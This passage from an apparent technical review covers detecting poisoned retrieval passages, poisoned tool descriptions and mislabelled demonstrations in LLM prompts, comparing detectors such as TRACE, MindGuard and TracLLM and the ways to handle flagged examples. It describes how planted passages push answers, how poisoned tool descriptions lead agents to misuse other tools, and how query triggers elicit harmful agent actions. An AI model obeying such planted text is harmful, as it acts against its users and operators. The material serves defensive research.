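| Questions on several documents | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Finding a passage | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Questions on research papers | 11 | 6 | 4 |

Tracing helped on four of the seven tests and made no difference on the others. That gain may be partly due to the monitor having been trained on short texts. A check took about eight seconds on average, so the paper suggests running it only before risky actions, such as executing shell commands.

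### Screening retrieved passages and tool descriptions

Tracing can also start before the model produces a wrong output. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for several retrieved passages that push the model towards the same words. Their method, TRACE, computes the gradient norm of each token in a passage for a stock phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". It keeps the five most influential tokens per passage, excluding punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase recurs in enough passages, TRACE treats it as a possible planted answer and repeats the calculation with it in place of the stock phrase. It raises an alarm if influential tokens recur again.

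The test of TRACE used six models with up to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions. The attacker planted five passages per question and the retriever picked five, so planted text could fill the whole prompt. Scores that flag the passage unlike the others fail then, but TRACE relies on agreement and can still work. With a balanced setting, it detected 88% of the poisoned prompts and raised false alarms on 13% of the clean ones, averaged over three of the models. A looser setting detected 95–100% on these models, taking about one second per question on two of them and nine on the third. RAGForensics, which uses a language model to judge the passages, detected 85–99% and took 5 to 17 seconds. That comparison doesn't include false alarms.

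Removing the punctuation filter raised the false-alarm rate from 13% to 73%. Even with the filter, only about 6% of alarms would be correct if one prompt in a hundred were poisoned. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screening step, and say that it isn't designed to find a single poisoned passage.

Poisoned tool descriptions call for a different comparison. An agent reads the descriptions of all its tools before it chooses one, and a planted sentence in one description can make it misuse another tool. The poisoned tool itself never has to run, so a log of the agent's actions may not reveal it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINDGUARD*, therefore measure how much attention the agent's tool call gives to each description. They first remove tokens that attract attention from everywhere, then square the remaining weights and add them up, so that many tiny weights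 count for little. For each tool that the agent did not call, the score is

A = w(uncalled tool) / (w(user's request) + w(called tool))

where w is the sum of squared weights. A call normally depends on the request and on the description of the called tool, so a high A suggests that a different description influenced it.

On Qwen3-8B, MindGuard caught 91% of the manipulated calls at a threshold of 0.9. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the normal calls made with a poisoned description present and none of those made in clean contexts. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 caught all the manipulated calls, but it also flagged 39% of the normal calls made with a poisoned description present and 7.5% of those in clean contexts. The 91% figure is uncertain by several percentage points because there were only 68 manipulated calls for this model. Across the models tested, when MindGuard detected an attack, it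 traced it to the right tool in at least 95% of cases. The check added less than a second because it reuses the attention weights from the original run.

### Why a cause need not be malicious

Traceback ranks passages by their effect on the output, whether or not the output is correct, so a highly ranked passage isn't necessarily poisoned. If a model correctly reports a train's departure time from a timetable, the timetable should rank first. The Reddit comment that caused the glue-on-pizza answer was written as a joke rather than an attack. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports it. A model can misread an accurate document and state something false, and deleting the document would be a mistake even though it caused the error.

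Clean passages that agree with each other can look like a coordinated attack. Chen and colleagues collected 17 sets of clean passages, each with at least three that supported the correct answer. TRACE raised false alarms on 39% of these sets, three times its usual rate, and in most of these alarms the suspicious phrase was the correct answer. MindGuard could have a similar problem with harmless tools. For example, a payment tool's description might include an instruction to look up the account balance first, which is a legitimate reason for it to influence a call to another tool.

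The highest-ranked passage may also have caused very little, because a model can answer from what it learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested whether the scores of several methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, distinguish such answers from ones that depend on the context. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the AUROCs were close to 0.5, or chance. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), scores for whole passages were somewhat better at telling whether an answer came from the context, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67. Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the context at only the disputed token raised the AUROC to 0.79. A maintainer should therefore trace the wrong name or number in a long answer rather than the whole answer.

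An attacker who knows which score a system uses may also adapt the planted text to it.

### From planted passages to demonstrations

Tracing works best when a few texts control one output, as some poisoned demonstrations do. *TracLLM* tested an agent for medical records with 50 past runs in its prompt, three of them poisoned so that a trigger in the query led to a harmful action. The method found at least 98% of the poisoned runs. Deleting the five runs it flagged cut the attack's success rate from 74–93% to 0–7%, depending on how the attacker had chosen the trigger. The stored runs serve as demonstrations, so the result applies directly to poisoned demonstrations of this kind.

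A flipped label usually has a much weaker effect, spread over many answers. On Bodner's easy queries, most answers stayed right when one of the three examples had a wrong label, so a maintainer would have no wrong answer to trace. When an answer does go wrong, correctly labelled examples may have contributed to it too. Suppose the model calls the comedy in the film-review prompt "negative". All ten demonstrations labelled "negative" may have made that answer more likely, but eight of them are labelled correctly. Even a perfect trace would return correct examples along with the two errors.

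A maintainer could instead trace many wrong answers and look for demonstrations that often contribute to them but rarely to right ones. This requires queries with known answers, and the result would be close to an estimate of query influence.

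## What to do with a flagged example

Suppose a detector ranks the comedy at position 3 of the film-review prompt as the most suspicious demonstration. The developer could delete it, correct its label, move it, give it less weight or ask a person to read it. If a user is waiting for a reply, the system could also withhold its answer. Deletion has by far the most evidence behind it, nearly all from classification tasks.

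### Deleting the lowest-scoring examples

*DETAIL* also applied its removal test, which deletes ten of 20 demonstrations, to its own query influence scores. It ran a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a closed model, using scores from Vicuna-7B. These are the accuracies after deletion, in percent:

| Dataset | Open model, by score | Open model, at random | GPT-3.5, by score | GPT-3.5, at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
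| Subj | 74.7 | 65.4 | 84.2 | 66.0 |
| SST-2 | 60.7 | 46.9 | 81.2 | 61.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 55.5 | 45.7 | 69.0 | 42.0 |
| AG News | 41.2 | 37.9 | 51.5 | 44.7 |

Deleting by score beat random deletion by about 9 points on average for the open model and about 18 for GPT-3.5. The table doesn't include results for the full prompt, so it doesn't show whether deleting nothing would have worked better. The random baseline for GPT-3.5 also looks unusually weak. It was 42.0% on Rotten Tomatoes, which is worse than guessing. In another *DETAIL* experiment, GPT-3.5 reached 78.8% on that dataset with all 20 demonstrations, three of them mislabelled. The two set-ups differ, but part of the 18-point gain may be due to the weak baseline.

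Benihaddadene and colleagues compared deleting rows with keeping the full context on their 38 tables. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones. With 40% of the labels wrong, deleting the rows with the lowest query influence raised balanced accuracy, with the largest gain when 40–45% of the rows were gone. With 20% wrong, deleting rows in a single batch lowered it below the full-context level once enough rows were gone. Deleting 5% at a time and recomputing the scores after each round kept it at or above that level.

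A method that detects wrong labels well isn't necessarily good for deciding which examples to delete. On one of the two models, DemoShapley found wrong labels as well as TICDA did, but deleting examples by its scores worked about as well as deleting them at random. The paper doesn't explain why. Even if a detector has a high AUROC, a developer should measure accuracy on queries with known answers after deleting examples.

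### Scoring again after each round

Rescoring helps partly because bad examples distort the scores of all the others. In the ridge surrogate with five demonstrations, two of them mislabelled, a wrong label has about twice the self-influence of a correct one (0.227 against 0.116). After the developer deletes one error, the surrogate fits the true pattern better, and the remaining error has more than five times the self-influence of a correct label (0.392 against 0.072).

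Each score is also valid only if all the other examples stay. Suppose three sarcastic reviews, all correctly labelled, have hidden states in a direction that no other review shares. With the same penalty as before, each has an influence of 0.016 on a sarcastic query, because the other two would support the right answer without it. A developer who deletes examples in a single batch could remove all three. If the developer deletes one and scores again, the influence of each of the other two rises to 0.037. The last one left would have an influence of 0.125, so rescoring makes the developer much more likely to keep it.

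The extra rounds take little time with a surrogate. Scoring a table by query influence took about five seconds on TabICLv2, so ten rounds would take less than a minute.

Repeated deletion can also make a mistake worse. If three of the five labels are wrong, so that self-influence flags the two correct ones, deleting one of those makes the other look even more like an error.

### Correcting, deleting or leaving alone

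Correcting a label restores a useful example, but correcting a label that was already right creates a new error. The best choice therefore depends on how often the flags are right. Let p be the share of flags that are right, g the accuracy that a correct example adds to a prompt, and h the accuracy that a wrong one costs. In a task with two classes, correcting means swapping the label. If the effects of examples simply add up, the average effects compared with a prompt that lacks the example are:

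- leave it: (1 − p)g − ph
- delete it: 0
- swap the label: pg − (1 − p)h

Deleting a flagged example is better than leaving it when p exceeds g/(g + h), and swapping its label is better than deleting it when p exceeds h/(g + h). Here p is the share of flags that are right, g is the accuracy a correct example adds, and h is the accuracy a wrong one removes. If a wrong example lowers accuracy twice as much as a correct one raises it, the developer should leave the example alone when fewer than a third of flags are right, delete it when between one and two thirds are, and swap the label when more than two thirds are.

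In the earlier base-rate calculation, 69% of the detector's flags were correct when 20% of the labels were wrong, which is barely enough to justify swapping. When 5% of the labels were wrong, only 32% of the flags were correct, so even deleting the flagged examples would do slightly more harm than good.

With more than two classes, a developer who corrects a flagged label also has to work out which label is right. Kang and colleagues' trained corrector did this with mixed results, so the developer should keep the original label alongside the new one.

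Deleting an example also makes room for another. Benihaddadene and colleagues' strategy, TICDA, uses their surrogate to choose which unlabelled rows people should label next. Averaged over the labelling process, its balanced accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 67.6% for choosing the rows the model was least sure about and 66.2% for choosing at random. Only TICDA used a labelled validation sample, though, which gave it an advantage.

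### Moving an example or giving it less weight

A developer who doesn't trust a flag enough to delete the example can instead move it to where it does less harm. *DETAIL* placed one mislabelled demonstration at different positions among 20 and averaged the results over many orderings of the others. Vicuna-7B was more accurate when the bad example was near the start or the end than when it was in between.

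*DETAIL* then reordered whole prompts by self-influence. On Subj and Rotten Tomatoes, it put the two most suspicious demonstrations first and sorted the rest from least to most suspicious, so that the other doubtful ones came last. On SST-2, it sorted everything from most to least suspicious. These are the gains over a random order, in percentage points:

| Model and prompt | Subj | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
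| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B, no planted errors | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Vicuna-7B, three wrong labels | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5, no planted errors | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5, three wrong labels | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The three wrong labels had lowered Vicuna-7B's performance by 6 to 11 points, and reordering recovered between a quarter and just under half of that loss. Most of the gain also appeared in prompts without planted errors, so reordering may have helped Vicuna-7B mainly by putting correct demonstrations in a better order. On GPT-3.5 the gain appeared only when the prompt contained errors, which is better evidence that the scores identified the errors.

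*DETAIL* chose its sorting rules after seeing how position affected accuracy, and one dataset needed a different rule from the other two, so a developer would have to test the effect of position on their own task. The start of the prompt seems the safer place for a doubtful example, because Nguyen and Wong found that examples had the most influence directly before the query. But moving it there may not help, since Kang and colleagues' reordering also put doubtful examples first and did badly on one task.

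A developer can't directly set the weight of an example in a prompt, only approximate it. One way is to add a word that shows confidence in each label, as Kang and colleagues did. Lowering an example's chance of being selected seems more promising, since it worked better than deletion in Askari and colleagues' tests.

### Asking a person or withholding the answer

A person can judge whether a sarcastic review has the right label, which a score based on agreement can't show. The rarer the errors are, the more examples the person must check to find each one. With ten errors among 1,000 examples, the detector above would flag 108 examples, nine of them errors. Checking those may take an afternoon for a fixed pool, but nobody can do that for every query to a busy service.

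Systems that act for their users have more reason to involve a person. In May 2026 guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies advise operators to configure agents to stop and pass uncertain cases to human reviewers. They also say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

No study of demonstrations seems to have tested withholding the answer, but the rate of needless refusals is easy to estimate. If the developer sets the threshold so that one clean prompt in twenty is flagged, the system needlessly refuses 5% of ordinary queries.

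Answering without the demonstrations would often be better than refusing. In Krishna Kumar's film-review tests, dropping all the demonstrations after an alarm would lower Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by about two points if the alarm was false, and raise it by 43 if every label was wrong. This fallback works only when the model can do the task without examples, so it fails when the labels follow a company's own rules.

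### When the model is closed

Deleting or moving an example requires no access to the model's internals, but computing the surrogate scores requires hidden states. The operator of a closed model therefore has to compute the scores on an open model and hope that they also apply to the closed one.

For language models, the only evidence for this is *DETAIL*'s two experiments with GPT-3.5. Both the model that supplied the scores and the model that used them date from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests on a closed model from 2026. *DETAIL* suggests that reordering clean prompts didn't help GPT-3.5 because a stronger model is less sensitive to order. Another possible reason is that the errors were the same for both models, but the best order of correct examples depended on the model.

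The evidence from tables is much newer. Benihaddadene and colleagues ranked rows with TabICLv2 or TabDPT and used the rankings, unchanged, to delete rows from the context of TabPFN-3, a model from 2026. These are its balanced accuracies, in percent:

| Rows deleted | Ranked by TabICLv2 | Ranked by TabDPT | At random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| 10% | 63.5 | 62.6 | 58.7 |
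| 20% | 65.0 | 64.0 | 58.3 |
| 50% | 64.4 | 63.4 | 56.6 |

Deleting 20% of the rows by TabICLv2's ranking raised the accuracy of a still newer version, TabPFN-3.5, from 60.4% to 64.5%. The paper doesn't give the share of wrong labels in this test, though its other deletion tests used 20% and 40%. It also doesn't compare the borrowed scores with scores from TabPFN-3 itself, so it is unclear how much accuracy the transfer lost.

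Scores used to find errors should transfer between models better than scores that measure usefulness, which often agreed poorly between models in Chang and Jia's tests. An operator can check the transfer with ordinary access to the closed model. They can delete the flagged examples from a sample of prompts and the same number of random examples from copies of those prompts, then compare the model's accuracy with each set on queries with known answers.

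### Before release, at every query or after an incident

The three natural times for a check allow very different amounts of computation:

| Time of the check | Delay for the user | How often it runs | Suitable methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before releasing a fixed prompt | None | Once per prompt and model version | Resampling, repeated deletion, human review |
| Before each answer, on retrieved examples | Every user waits | Once per query | Scores from a single run of the model |
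| After an incident | None | Once per incident | Tracing with many runs of the model |

A fixed prompt is the easiest case. Even the 2,100 runs in the earlier leave-one-out example take little compute compared with the million queries the prompt will be used for. The developer can also check the effect of each deletion before any user sees the result.

Checking each retrieved set is harder. *DETAIL* took between 5 and 10 seconds per prompt to compute influence over its validation queries. Most users would notice that wait, and at five seconds each, a million queries would need about 1,400 hours on a graphics processor. Self-influence is faster because it needs no validation queries, but it has little to compare when the retriever picks only three or four examples. For small sets, screening the whole pool in advance is probably more useful.

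Some checks can reuse the run that produced the answer, as MindGuard does for tool calls. MindGuard needs the model's attention weights, so Wang and colleagues intend it for companies that run their own models and organisations that host open ones. An ordinary customer of a closed model can't use it. The operator can reduce the total delay by running checks only before risky actions, as *AgentWatcher* suggests.

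An audit after an incident can take minutes or hours, but it depends on records from before the incident. The investigator needs the exact demonstrations, their order, the query, the output and the model version. The order is necessary because it affects both the model's answer and the surrogate's scores.

### Finding the source, and protecting unusual examples

A flag can help an investigator even if deleting the example wouldn't change accuracy. Suppose we know who supplied each example in a pool, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of good examples. A contributor with 40 good entries should have about two flags. If false flags are independent, twelve or more would occur by chance less than once in a million times. An investigator who found twelve could then read all 40 of the contributor's entries, including the 28 that the detector didn't flag.

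The contributor may still have done nothing wrong. Rare examples have high leverage, so someone who writes in a dialect or records unusual cases could produce the same cluster of flags with correct labels. An automatic filter would delete these examples and leave the model with less evidence about the people or cases they describe.

None of the deletion experiments measured this harm, and it may not show up in average accuracy. Suppose 5% of queries come from speakers of a dialect. If deletion lowers accuracy by 20 points on their queries and raises it by 2 points on everyone else's, overall accuracy still rises by 0.9 points. Balanced accuracy may also miss the problem, because it gives equal weight to classes but not to groups of people within a class. A maintainer who knows which groups matter can compare how often the detector flags examples from each group, and measure accuracy on each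 group's queries before and after deletion.

Automatic deletion could also help an attacker, who could plant a cluster of wrong examples so that the filter deletes a correct one nearby.

Moving a flagged example out of the retriever's reach, rather than deleting it, lets the maintainer restore it after a false alarm and keeps the evidence for the investigator. Microsoft's *Manage agentic memory safety* similarly advises operators to keep enough history of an agent's memory to investigate incidents and roll back changes. It also recommends tracking where a stored entry has spread, because the effects of a faulty entry can persist through later runs even after the entry is deleted.

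### Official guidance and current practice

Government guidance concentrates on records of where data came from. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US's NSA, CISA and FBI and agencies from three other countries, covers data for operating AI systems as well as for training them. It recommends a signed, append-only ledger of changes, partly to help identify the source of maliciously modified data. Such a ledger can show who supplied a film review and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether its original label was right.

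The NSA also advises against storing suspicious data at all. Following this advice literally for a pool of examples would discard evidence and some correct examples, so keeping an isolated copy seems a reasonable compromise.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners discuss the contents of the prompt in more detail in their guidance on agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They say that agents should consider how far they can trust each data source, and they advise operators to log what an agent retrieves and monitor how it uses its memory. They also want agents to show where the key parts of a response came from, and recommend interpretability tools for understanding an agent's decisions. Attribution scores could help with both, but the guidance doesn't name a method or set a target for accuracy.

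NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) recommends collecting, retaining and analysing evidence after an incident. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them. An incident is defined as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. Copying a bad run from its own memory could count, but following an example planted by an attacker probably would not.

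Industry treats the origin of data as a security matter too. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reproduces a 2026 list of critical risks from the security project OWASP, which includes memory and context poisoning. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), several respondents to a NIST consultation raised the same concern. Cloudflare, for instance, proposed cryptographic proof of where data came from. These are proposals to the government, so they don't show what companies already do.

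Microsoft gives the clearest account of practice, describing its own protections for assistants with memory. Each interaction that uses memory produces an audit record of the identity and source involved. A content filter checks stored entries before they enter the prompt, and a monitoring system compares the audit records with other security data to look for poisoning. Microsoft lists slower retrieval and the cost of keeping logs as drawbacks. It does not mention attribution scores, and no company seems to have published an account of using them to screen demonstrations in a live product.
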